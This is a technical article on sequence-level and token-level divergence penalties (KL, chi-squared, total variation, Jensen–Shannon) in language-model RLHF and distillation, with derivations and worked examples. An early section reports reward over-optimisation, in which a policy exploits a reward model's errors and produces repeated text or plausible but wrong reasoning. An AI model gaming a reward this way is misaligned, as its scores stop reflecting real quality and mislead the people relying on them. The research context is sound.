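# Sequence-level and token-level divergence penalties in autoregressive language models

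## How a divergence penalty keeps a model near its reference

A divergence penalty is a term added to a language model's training objective to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself, called the reference. It is used mainly in reinforcement learning, where the model produces responses, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. Training on the score alone would move the model towards whatever scores best, so the penalty lowers the objective as the model moves away from the reference. The distance between the two models can be measured by comparing the probabilities they give to whole responses or to each token along the way, and the two comparisons usually give different numbers.

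A language model reads and writes text as tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far (together, the prefix), the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A sampler draws one token and appends it, and the model computes fresh probabilities from the longer prefix. This goes on until the draw lands on a special end token. Models that work this way are autoregressive, and the probability of a whole response y is a product of next-token probabilities:

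π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

The last factor is the probability of the end token, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) write out explicitly in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. Without this factor, the probabilities of all responses of all lengths would not add up to one.

The policy, π, is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The penalty keeps π close to a frozen reference model, π0. This is usually the checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. *ARMOR* (2026), which studies long training runs, instead resets the reference to the best policy found so far.

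### The objective and the reason for it

Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π(·|x)‖π0(·|x))

where r is the reward, the average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy samples, D is some measure of difference between the two models, and β sets its price. The usual D is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π0), which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) over responses sampled from the policy. With that choice the best policy has a closed form, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use as the target in their experiments:

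π_opt(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

If two responses are equally probable under the reference and their rewards differ by one unit, the optimal policy favours the better one by a factor of about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under the optimal policy, whatever its reward.

Maximising the reward alone can make a language model worse, because the reward is usually an imperfect stand-in for what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons between pairs of responses. Those comparisons cover a small part of what a language model could write. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, describe how the policy moves into regions where the reward model has little data and exploits its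 errors there, so the measured score rises while real quality falls. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, floods of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer among the results.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels and optimised policies against the proxies. As the KL divergence from the initial policy grew, the gold score rose at first and then fell. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without an explicit KL penalty. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training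 early would. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. Taken at face value, it means that the penalty helps only by limiting how far the policy moves from the initial one.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a theoretical limit on how much true reward a policy can gain within a KL budget of K. It models the true rewards of responses as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and assumes that the reference has no information about which responses are better. The gain is then at most σ√(2K), so doubling the limit takes four times the budget. The amount of data sets a second limit, which grows only with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Raising the budget beyond roughly log M therefore adds no true reward and risks over-optimising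 the proxy. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons tested the dependence on M. The predicted curve fitted well (R² between 0.970 and 0.992 with noiseless labels), but for the smallest proxy a plain log M fitted almost as well, so the experiments give stronger evidence for slow growth than for its exact shape.

Not everyone thinks the penalty is essential. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a flawed reward without fixing the reward. It also cites recent training on reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards that omits the KL term. The penalty is still standard for learned rewards; Lambert finds it in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

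### A family of divergences

KL is one member of a larger family. Write u for the likelihood ratio π/π0, the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. Pick a convex function f with f(1) = 0, called the generator, and average f(u) under the reference:

D_f(π‖π0) = E under π0 of f(π/π0) = Σ_y π0(y|x) · f(π(y|x)/π0(y|x))

An f-divergence is the average of f(u) under the reference π0, where u is the ratio of the model's probability to the reference's and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. When the models agree everywhere, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. Single terms can be negative, but the divergence cannot, because the average of u under π0 is 1 and, for a convex f, the average of f(u) is at least f of the average.

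The generator determines which departures from the reference are penalized heavily. The table's "Taking up" column gives the total penalty when the policy raises a response's probability from one in a million to one in ten and scales down all other probabilities in proportion. The "Dropping" column gives the penalty for the opposite move, from one in ten to one in a million. Logarithms are natural.

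| Divergence | Generator f(u) | Taking up | Dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖π0) | u log u | 1.06 | 0.105 |
| Forward KL, KL(π0‖π) | −log u | 0.105 | 1.06 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)] | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Total variation | ½∣u − 1∣ | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 10,000 | 0.111 |

Reverse KL penalizes the policy for producing what the reference rarely produces. Forward KL penalizes it for giving too little probability to what the reference does produce, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Jensen–Shannon compares each model with the average of the two, so it penalizes both kinds of change equally, and it never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it depends only on how much probability moves. Raising a response's probability to one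 in ten adds practically the same penalty whether it started at one in a million or one in a trillion. Chi-squared penalizes the square of the relative change in probability, so the penalty is very large for making a rare response common and small for abandoning a common one.

(The Jensen–Shannon generator often appears in print without the leading ½, as in the tables of Wu and colleagues and of Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*. That version yields twice the usual divergence, so the same β bites twice as hard.)

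These differences also affect the optimal policy. Wang and colleagues solve the objective for a general f and find that, for any response with nonzero probability under the optimal policy, the likelihood ratio is (f′)⁻¹((r − λ)/β), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The inverse (f′)⁻¹ is exponential for reverse KL and linear for chi-squared. At β = 1, ten extra units of reward multiply the ratio by about 22,000 under reverse KL and add 5 to it under chi-squared. This is consistent with earlier work, cited by Wu and colleagues, in which a penalty mixing chi-squared with KL resisted over-optimisation better than reverse KL alone.

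The two KL directions also behave differently in practice. *ARMOR* trained with a reverse KL penalty and measured both directions as β increased. Reverse KL shrank drastically, while forward KL fell much more slowly and stayed disproportionately large. This is to be expected, because reverse KL strongly penalizes responses that are unlikely under the reference but barely penalizes the model for no longer producing some of the reference's responses.

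### Which KL is the reverse one

Below, reverse KL means KL(π‖π0), with the policy first, and forward KL means KL(π0‖π). This is the common usage in alignment work, and *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) defines the terms the same way. Tang and Munos, however, treat KL(π‖π0) as the plain KL and call KL(π0‖π) "reverse-KL".

Tables of generators can cause a subtler confusion, because the label for each f depends on which distribution is in the numerator of the ratio. *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) trains a small student model to imitate a fixed teacher, and the ratio inside f is teacher over student. Its table therefore lists t log t as "KL" and −log t as "reverse KL", the opposite of the labels above, even though reverse KL still means the direction with the trained model first.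 *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses the same labels for a ratio between two generic distributions P and Q. Substituting the policy for P and the reference for Q makes "reverse KL" mean KL(π0‖π).

The fixed model can also differ. *CPGD* (2025) uses "forward KL" for a divergence from the behaviour policy, the slightly older copy of the policy that generated the current samples. This penalty limits the size of each update but does not hold the model near its original reference. Because conventions vary so much, the formula is a safer guide than the name.

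### One action or a chain of choices

The definition of D_f sums over responses, so it treats each response as a single action. The model receives a prompt, picks one of all possible responses, and collects a reward. Wu and colleagues set up RLHF this way, as a contextual bandit, a decision problem with one choice per round. A response can also be treated as a series of next-token choices, each with its own prefix and its own distribution over the vocabulary. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that, as training is usually set up, making these choices is equivalent to choosing a whole response at once, because appending a token has a fully predictable effect and the reward comes only at the end.

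For the reward, the choice of view may matter little. For the penalty it matters a good deal, because each view has its own divergence. The sequence-level divergence is the D_f above, between the two models' distributions over whole responses. The token-level divergence compares their next-token distributions at one prefix s:

D_f(π(·|s)‖π0(·|s)) = Σ_v π0(v|s) · f(π(v|s)/π0(v|s))

where v runs over the vocabulary. This yields one number per prefix. A response of 500 tokens has 500 prefixes, and a training algorithm usually adds up the 500 numbers or averages them. It also has to get the prefixes from somewhere: from responses the policy writes, from responses the reference writes, or from a stored dataset. Whichever model or dataset supplies them is the prefix distribution. The sequence-level divergence leaves no such choice open, since its definition already fixes the weight of every response.

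The sequence-level divergence is hard to use directly because it has a term for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 500 tokens, and even five-token responses number 10²⁵. Amini and colleagues put no limit on length, which makes the set of responses infinite, and they conclude that we cannot in general expect to compute the KL divergence between two neural language models exactly.

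The token-level sum has 100,000 terms per prefix, or 50 million for the whole response, but most of the computation it needs happens when the models are run. Running a model once over a finished response gives its probability for every vocabulary token at every position. The sample code in Lambert's book does this for the policy and then the reference. Amini and colleagues also use these probabilities to compute the next-token KL exactly at each sampled prefix.

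Sampling can also be used to estimate sequence-level divergences. The likelihood ratio of a 500-token response is the product of its token likelihood ratios, so computing it takes only 500 pairs of probabilities. Averaging exactly over all 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible responses is infeasible. For reverse KL, however, the sequence-level value equals the expected sum of token-level values along responses sampled from the policy, so it can be estimated from those token-level values. A limit of 10 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) for a 500-token response, roughly the largest KL that Gao and colleagues reached by picking the best of 60,000 samples, therefore averages 0.02 nats per token. Most other f-divergences can't be converted this way.

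## Why KL splits into token terms and other divergences do not

Reverse KL splits into token terms because it averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a response. That ratio is a product of token-level ratios, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Other f-divergences average a different function of the ratio, so each token's contribution depends on how far the two models have already diverged earlier in the response. A sum of ordinary token-level divergences omits this dependence.

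A model with two tokens, "yes" and "no", and fixed-length responses illustrates the difference. At every position, whatever came before, the reference π0 gives each token probability 0.5, and the policy π gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2. The token likelihood ratios are 1.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no". At a single position, reverse KL is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 = 0.193, chi-squared is 0.5 · 0.6² + 0.5 · 0.6² = 0.36, and total variation is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

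### Reverse KL, one line at a time

Write rₜ for the likelihood ratio of token t (r is a ratio here, not a reward) and T for the number of tokens. Both models build a response's probability by multiplying next-token probabilities, so the ratio for the whole response is also a product:

π(y|x)/π0(y|x) = r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T

Taking logarithms gives

log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) = log r₁ + log r₂ + … + log r_T

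Reverse KL is the average of the left-hand side over responses that the policy writes. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

KL(π‖π0) = E_π[log r₁] + E_π[log r₂] + … + E_π[log r_T]

Now take the term for token t. Its value depends on the prefix and on token t itself, and on nothing that comes later. Whatever those are, the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, so the later tokens average out. That leaves an average in two stages: the policy writes a prefix sₜ, and then the policy draws the next token. Averaging log rₜ over that draw gives the token-level KL at sₜ, by definition. Hence

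KL(π‖π0) = Σₜ E over prefixes sₜ from π of KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π0(·|sₜ))

This is the chain rule for KL. In the example, the two-token responses have ratios 2.56 (two yeses), 0.64 (one of each) and 0.16 (two noes). These cases have probabilities 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 under the policy, so the sequence-level KL is 0.64 log 2.56 + 0.32 log 0.64 + 0.04 log 0.16 = 0.385, twice the per-token KL of 0.193.

To handle responses of different lengths, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, treat a finished response as if both models kept repeating the end token with probability 1 up to the maximum length. The ratio at each extra position is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the padding adds nothing. If the policy can write a response that the reference cannot, the KL is infinite. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*,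 note that the identity still holds in this case, with infinity on both sides. A language model's final layer gives every token some positive probability, so this happens only if a later step sets some of those probabilities to zero.

### Forward KL takes its prefixes from the reference

The same steps work for forward KL. It averages log(π0(y|x)/π(y|x)) over responses from the reference, the logarithm again becomes a sum, and the later tokens again average out. But now the reference writes the prefixes as well:

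KL(π0‖π) = Σₜ E over prefixes sₜ from π0 of KL(π0(·|sₜ)‖π(·|sₜ))

In the example each token contributes 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) = 0.223, and a two-token response 0.446.

The source of the prefixes makes no difference in the example, because the probabilities are the same at every position. It matters when the policy's probabilities depend on earlier tokens. Suppose the policy still gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2 at the first position, repeats those probabilities at the second position after a "no", and matches the reference after a "yes". The second position then adds 0.193 after a "no" and nothing after a "yes". The policy writes "no" first a fifth of the time, so the reverse KL is 0.193 + 0.2 · 0.193 = 0.231. With prefixes from the reference, which starts with "no" half the time, the sum is 0.193 + 0.5 · 0.193 = 0.289. This sum is a valid penalty, but it is not the reverse KL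 between the two distributions over responses.

In a sequence-level KL, the model in the first argument supplies the prefixes, so the direction of the KL determines the prefix distribution. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, draw this conclusion for distilling a teacher model into a student. Sequence-level reverse KL requires training on the student's own text, and forward KL on the teacher's.

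An objective defined at the token level can combine either KL direction with prefixes from either the teacher or the student. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested all four pairings by distilling teachers with 4 and 8 billion parameters into a student with 0.6 billion on mathematical problems. With everything else matched, student prefixes gave an average accuracy 1.80 points higher than teacher prefixes. In two of the four pairings, the sum of the token-level KL terms is not a sequence-level KL in either direction.

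### One identity for every generator

For a general generator f there is no logarithm to turn the product into a sum. There is a more modest trick, which is to follow f along the response and record how much it changes at each token. For three tokens,

f(r₁r₂r₃) = [f(r₁) − f(1)] + [f(r₁r₂) − f(r₁)] + [f(r₁r₂r₃) − f(r₁r₂)]

The intermediate values cancel in pairs, so the sum telescopes for sequences of any length, and f(1) = 0 by the definition of a generator.

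Let w be the prefix ratio, the product of the token likelihood ratios so far, with w = 1 before the first token. Each bracket then has the form f(w·r) − f(w), where r is the next token's ratio. The sequence-level divergence averages f under the reference, and each bracket depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so the later tokens average out exactly as before. The result is

D_f(π‖π0) = Σₜ E over prefixes sₜ from π0 of Σ_v π0(v|sₜ) · [f(w·r_v) − f(w)]

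where v runs over the vocabulary and r_v is the likelihood ratio of token v at that prefix.

This identity is exact for every f-divergence. For a fixed w, the function in the brackets is convex in r and equals zero at r = 1, so it is itself a generator. Every sequence-level f-divergence is therefore a sum of token-level f-divergences, and since none of the terms can be negative, lengthening a response never lowers the total. However, the generator at each prefix depends on w, whereas an ordinary token-level sum uses f(r), the generator for the first token, at every prefix.

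Two facts make the identity easy to use. First, r averages to 1 under the reference's next-token distribution, so any multiple of r − 1 inside the brackets averages to zero. Second, the reference's probability of a prefix times w is the policy's probability of that prefix, so averaging over reference prefixes with weight w is the same as averaging over policy prefixes.

For forward KL, f(u) = −log u, so the bracket is −log(w·r) + log w = −log r. The prefix ratio w cancels, leaving the ordinary token-level forward KL, with prefixes drawn from the reference.

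For reverse KL, f(u) = u log u and the bracket is w · r log r + w log w · (r − 1). The second term averages to zero. The first averages to w times the token-level reverse KL, and weighting by w turns an average over reference prefixes into an average over policy prefixes, which recovers the chain rule. For either KL, the prefix ratio only determines which model the prefixes come from.

### Chi-squared, total variation and Jensen–Shannon

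With chi-squared, f(u) = (u − 1)², and the bracket is w²(r² − 1) − 2w(r − 1). Under the reference's next-token distribution, the second term averages to zero and r² − 1 averages to the token-level chi-squared. Each token therefore contributes this chi-squared multiplied by w², averaged over reference prefixes. One factor of w converts this into an average over policy prefixes. The other remains as a weight, which grows with every token that the policy favours more than the reference does.

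Leinster's *A short characterization of relative entropy* (2017) gives a chain rule for a family of divergences with a parameter q. The rule weights each prefix by its probability under the first distribution raised to the power q, times its probability under the second raised to the power 1 − q. With the policy as the first distribution and the reference as the second, setting q = 1 gives KL, and the weight is the policy's probability. Setting q = 2 gives chi-squared, and the weight is the reference's probability times w², where w is the policy's probability of the prefix divided by the reference's.

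In the example, w² after one token averages 0.5 · 2.56 + 0.5 · 0.16 = 1.36 under the reference. The second token's chi-squared of 0.36 is multiplied by this average, so it contributes 1.36 · 0.36 = 0.49, and the two-token chi-squared is 0.85, against a token sum of 0.72. Each further token multiplies the average of w² by 1.36. At 100 tokens the total is 1.36¹⁰⁰ − 1, about 2 × 10¹³, against a token sum of 36, and the last token accounts for about a quarter of that total.

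| Divergence | One token | Two tokens, whole response | Two tokens, token sum | 100 tokens, whole response | 100 tokens, token sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.193 | 0.385 | 0.385 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Forward KL | 0.223 | 0.446 | 0.446 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Chi-squared | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 2 × 10¹³ | 36 |
| Total variation | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.6 | 0.999 | 30 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.051 | 0.097 | 0.101 | 0.69 | 5.1 |

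The responses that contribute most to the enormous chi-squared value contain about 94 yeses out of 100. The reference typically produces about 50 and the policy about 80, and the policy reaches 94 or more in fewer than one response in 10,000. A penalty on the whole-response chi-squared therefore mostly penalizes responses that are unlikely to appear in an ordinary batch of samples. This also makes the chi-squared very hard to estimate by sampling.

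Total variation can instead miss differences in next-token probabilities. Its generator, ½|u − 1|, is two straight lines that meet at u = 1. If w is above 1 and no possible next token can bring the ratio below 1, the bracket is ½w(r − 1) for every token, which averages to zero. The average is also zero if w is below 1 and no next token can raise the ratio above 1. A token position therefore adds to total variation only if some possible next token can move the ratio across 1.

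In the example, the next token can move the ratio w across 1 only while w lies between 0.625 and 2.5. After an opening "yes", w is 1.6 and a "no" would lower it to 0.64, so the second token adds 0.18 to the total variation. After an opening "no", w is 0.4 and even a "yes" raises it only to 0.64, so the second token adds nothing. The reference opens with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, so the second token adds 0.09 on average, which brings the total variation over two tokens to 0.39. After two yeses, w is 2.56 and the third token adds nothing. The policy could put any probability between 0.5 and 0.8 on "yes" at that position without changing the total variation over three-token responses.

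The token sum is still an upper bound on the sequence-level total variation. For w above 1, a token's contribution is the average of 1 − w·r over the next tokens, counting negative values as zero, and it can only shrink as w grows. For w below 1, it is the same average of w·r − 1, and it can only shrink as w falls. Each token therefore adds at most its ordinary total variation, which is its contribution at w = 1. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, use the triangle inequality to prove this bound for a model trained towards the distribution of real text, and build a training loss on it.

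As the two models approach each other, the gap between the two sides of the bound closes, but only because both sides go to zero, and the bound stays loose in relative terms. They describe it as becoming tight in this limit, which is true only of the absolute gap. Suppose the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 at each token and the other model gives it 0.50. Over 100 tokens, the total variation between the two response distributions is about 0.08, while the sum of the per-token total variations is 1.0. The probability ratio between the models rises and falls over the response, so later tokens cancel much of the difference that earlier tokens add. A sum of absolute values doesn't account for this cancellation.

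Token-level KL gives a better bound on the total variation of the whole response than token-level total variation does. Pinsker's inequality, one of the standard facts that Arnon and colleagues list, bounds total variation above by the square root of half the KL (in nats). The KL over those 100 tokens is exactly 100 times the per-token KL, or 0.02, so the bound is 0.1, while the true value is 0.08. The chain rule gives the whole-response KL exactly, so the only loss comes from converting it to total variation at the end.

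Jensen–Shannon also levels off, for a reason that has a neat interpretation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether the policy or the reference writes a response, and a reader then tries to guess which model it was. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the amount of information, in nats, that the response gives the reader. After a prefix with ratio w, the probability that the policy is the author is w/(1 + w). Applying the KL chain rule to each half of the Jensen–Shannon divergence shows that a token's contribution at that prefix is

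w/(1 + w) · KL(π(·|s)‖m) + 1/(1 + w) · KL(π0(·|s)‖m)

where m is the average of the two next-token distributions with weights w/(1 + w) and 1/(1 + w), and the prefixes come from whichever model the coin picked. At w = 1 this is the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence. At other values it is a lopsided version.

Once the reader is nearly sure which model wrote the text, another token adds little information. For example, a prefix of 20 tokens with the policy's usual mix of 16 yeses and 4 noes has a likelihood ratio of about 47, so the probability that the policy wrote it is 98 per cent. The next token then contributes 0.0045 to the sequence-level Jensen-Shannon divergence, compared with 0.051 for the first token. The total can never exceed log 2, the information in one coin toss, and at 100 tokens it has nearly reached that limit. The ordinary token-level values add up to 5.1 by then and would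 keep growing with every further token.

If a penalty uses the whole-response version of total variation or Jensen–Shannon, a policy that has clearly departed from the reference early in a response incurs almost no further penalty for departing from it later. The token sum counts the divergence at every position in full. Practical penalties based on these divergences generally use the token sum or a variant of it, so they apply a different constraint from the whole-response one their name suggests.

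### Which divergences could add up

It is natural to ask whether some cleverer choice of f would behave like KL. Cruz, Calmon and Yu (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Tensorizable f-divergences*, settle this for independent positions. They call an f-divergence tensorizable if the divergence d₁ at one position and d₂ at another are enough to work out the divergence for the pair, by any formula at all. They then prove that the formula must be

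d₁ + d₂ + γ · d₁ · d₂

for some constant γ that depends only on f. The main step is short. An f-divergence is an average of f over the distribution of the likelihood ratio, so it is linear in that distribution. If the value for the pair depends on the first position only through d₁, it has to be linear in d₁ too, and likewise in d₂. When one position has zero divergence, the formula must also return the other's value. Nothing except the expression above meets all of these conditions.

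Chi-squared has γ = 1, and the example confirms it: 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.36² = 0.85. Plain addition requires γ = 0, and there the theorem leaves very little. The generator has to be

f(u) = A · u log u − B · log u + E · (u − 1)

with A and B zero or positive. The last term averages to zero and has no effect. So the only f-divergences that add up over independent positions are reverse KL, forward KL and weighted sums of the two. (Cruz and colleagues use the name "reverse KL" for the −log u term, the opposite of the usage here.) *All you need is log* (2026) states the same result in its survey of earlier characterisations.

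Where γ is not zero, f must be a power of u, up to scaling and the same harmless term. Chi-squared and the squared Hellinger distance are examples. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon have neither this form nor the form required when γ is zero, so no formula combines their per-position values into the sequence value. Two examples show this for total variation. In the running example, the total variation is 0.3 at each position and 0.39 over two positions. If instead the reference gives "yes" probability 0.7 and the policy gives it 1, the total variation is again 0.3 at each position, but it is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 over two positions. A formula that used only the per-position values would have to give the same result in both examples.

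The negative half of the result applies to language models, even though their next token depends heavily on its prefix, because models with independent positions are a special case of autoregressive models. In that case, it does not matter where the prefixes come from. If a divergence's token-level values always added up to its sequence-level value under some prefix distribution, they would have to do so here too. Changing the prefix distribution therefore cannot make the token-level values of chi-squared or Jensen–Shannon always add up to the sequence-level value. Both KLs add up without independence, by the chain rule, though a weighted sum of them needs prefixes from both models, one set for each KL.

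Cruz and colleagues point out that the sum of two tensorizable divergences is not generally tensorizable. A penalty that mixes chi-squared with KL, like the one that resisted over-optimisation better than KL alone, is an example. Its value for the pair depends on the chi-squared and KL parts separately, so it can't be computed from only the combined value at each position.

Leinster's paper derives KL without assuming an f-divergence. Suppose a rule assigns a number to each pair of distributions (p, q), and the number does not depend on the order in which the outcomes are listed, is zero when p = q, and satisfies the chain rule with prefixes drawn from p. If the rule also meets a mild technical condition (measurability), it must be a constant multiple of KL(p‖q). Leinster's later book, *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), also contains the theorem and traces its origins.

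The proof shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the policy is certain to write two particular tokens, and the reference gives probability α to the first and β to the second given the first. Let L(p) be the penalty when the policy is certain of an outcome with reference probability p. By the chain rule, the penalty for the two tokens is L(α) + L(β). The pair is also a single outcome with reference probability αβ, so L(αβ) = L(α) + L(β). A measurable function that turns products into sums must be a multiple of the logarithm. The rest of the proof extends this from certain outcomes to all distributions.

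The requirement that the divergence be zero for equal distributions rules out the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log π0(y|x) under the policy. Leinster notes that the cross-entropy satisfies the other three conditions. It also splits exactly into token terms, but it does not measure distance because it stays positive when the two models are identical.

One way around the theorem is to use a divergence that is not an f-divergence, such as the logarithm of 1 + chi-squared. This is a Rényi divergence, a family that *All you need is log* describes as logarithms of quantities built from powers of the two probabilities. In the example, it is log 1.36 = 0.307 per token and 30.7 for 100 tokens, so it adds up, but only because the positions are independent. In general, the weights w² are inside the logarithm, and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. The sum of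 the token-level values therefore differs from the sequence-level value unless the token-level value is the same at every prefix.

### When all smooth divergences agree

For small changes the choice of f hardly matters. If every ratio is close to 1, a smooth generator is well approximated by a parabola around u = 1. Its slope there has no effect, because u − 1 averages to zero, and only its curvature f″(1) is left:

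D_f(π‖π0) ≈ ½ · f″(1) · E under π0 of (u − 1)²

The average on the right is chi-squared, so near the reference every smooth f-divergence is a fixed multiple of every other. The curvature is 1 for both KLs, 2 for chi-squared and ¼ for Jensen–Shannon, so each KL is about half of chi-squared and Jensen–Shannon is about an eighth. This approximation is fairly close at a single position even in the running example, where the ratios are as far from 1 as 1.6 and 0.4. Chi-squared there is 0.36, half of which is 0.18, and the two KLs are 0.193 and 0.223. Total variation scales differently because its generator has a corner at 1. Halving the change in probabilities halves total variation but reduces the others to about a quarter.

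Zucchet and Linderman use this fact to argue that the choice between the two KLs makes no difference to a student that is already close to its teacher, meaning that the log-ratio is small on every token. A small average KL does not guarantee this, because KL gives little weight to large relative changes on rare tokens. Suppose the policy raises one token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and scales the others down to match. Reverse KL is then 0.006 and forward KL is 0.001, so both are small but differ by a factor of six, while chi-squared is 1.0.

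Trained models do concentrate their changes in a few positions. Meng and colleagues compared the next-token distributions of 32-billion-parameter base models with those of versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and found that most positions had barely changed. They then generated responses with the base model, but used the trained model's choice at the positions where the distributions differed most. Replacing fewer than 4 per cent of the tokens, about 38 per response, raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from about 8 per cent to over 25 per cent, the trained model's level. An average over all positions mostly reflects the ones that hardly changed. Even at the high-divergence positions, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three in at least 80 per cent of cases. The one-in-a-million example is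 therefore extreme, but the small-change approximation is least accurate at the positions that matter.

Length is the more general obstacle. The approximation holds for a whole response only if the whole-response ratio stays near 1, and that ratio is a product of hundreds of factors. For the policy that gives "yes" probability 0.6 against the reference's 0.5, the per-token reverse KL is 0.0201, forward KL is 0.0204 and half of chi-squared is 0.0200, so the three are nearly the same at the token level. But over a response of 500 such tokens, KL is 10 nats, while chi-squared is 1.04⁵⁰⁰ − 1, about 3 × 10⁸. The Jensen–Shannon divergence of the whole response cannot exceed 0.69, although its token-level values add up to 2.5.

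The agreement breaks down well before token 500. Each "yes" multiplies the prefix ratio by 1.2 and each "no" by 0.8, so log w behaves like a random walk. After 25 tokens its standard deviation is about 1, and prefix ratios of 1/3 or 3 are common. As a rough guide, when the individual changes are small and fairly even, the small-change approximation holds for a whole response while its total KL is well under 1 nat. A penalty that allows 10 nats is far outside that range, even if the change at each token is small.

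In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjust a frozen model at run time by adding a small vector to its last hidden state at each position, and they replace the sequence-level reverse KL with a quadratic approximation. They prove that, for a fixed response length, the gradient of the approximation matches the true gradient when the vectors are small. Their bound on the error at one position includes a sum over all earlier vectors and a sum over the squares of all later ones. If the vectors are equal in size, the bound therefore grows in proportion to the length of the response, and a response twice as long needs vectors half as large to guarantee the same relative accuracy.

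## Token-level substitutes for Jensen–Shannon, total variation and other divergences

Any f-divergence between two models' responses is a sum of token terms, but for everything except the two KLs each term depends on the prefix ratio w. Most published losses leave w out. They take an ordinary divergence between the two next-token distributions at each prefix and add up the results. How this sum relates to the whole-response divergence depends on the divergence and on where the prefixes come from:

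| Token-level sum | Prefixes from | Relation to the whole-response value |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Policy or reference | Upper bound |
| Jensen–Shannon, mixture weighted by w | Half from each model | Equal |
| Jensen–Shannon, half-and-half mixture | Half from each model | Upper bound |
| Chi-squared | Policy or reference | No fixed order; too small if tokens are independent |
| Forward KL, KL(π0‖π) | Reference | Equal |
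| Forward KL, KL(π0‖π) | Policy or a dataset | No fixed order |

Reinforcement learning already generates samples from the policy. Sampling prefixes from the reference requires an extra round of generation, but the reference is frozen, so the same prefixes can be reused throughout the run.

### Total variation

Ji and colleagues prove that the token sum is an upper bound on the total variation between whole responses, and their proof also shows which prefixes are allowed.

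Imagine a series of hybrid writers. Hybrid t writes the first t tokens of a response with the reference and the rest with the policy. Hybrid 0 is then the policy itself, and hybrid T, for a response of T tokens, is the reference. By the triangle inequality, the total variation between the two ends is at most the sum of the total variations between neighbours. Hybrids t − 1 and t both write the first t − 1 tokens with the reference and both finish with the policy. They differ only in which model draws token t, so the distance between them is the token-level total variation at position t, averaged over prefixes from the reference. Adding up the steps gives

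TV(π, π0) ≤ Σₜ E over prefixes sₜ from π0 of TV(π(·|sₜ), π0(·|sₜ))

If the policy writes the opening tokens and the reference writes the rest, the same argument gives the same bound, but with prefixes sampled from the policy. Wen and colleagues average the two versions in their distillation loss. The average is also a valid bound, but never tighter than the smaller of the two.

If the prefixes come from a third source, the sum of token-level divergences is not guaranteed to bound the whole-response total variation from above. Suppose the two models sometimes open with "no" and differ only in what they write after it, while a stored dataset contains only responses that open with "yes". The token-level divergences on the dataset then sum to zero, although the whole-response total variation is positive.

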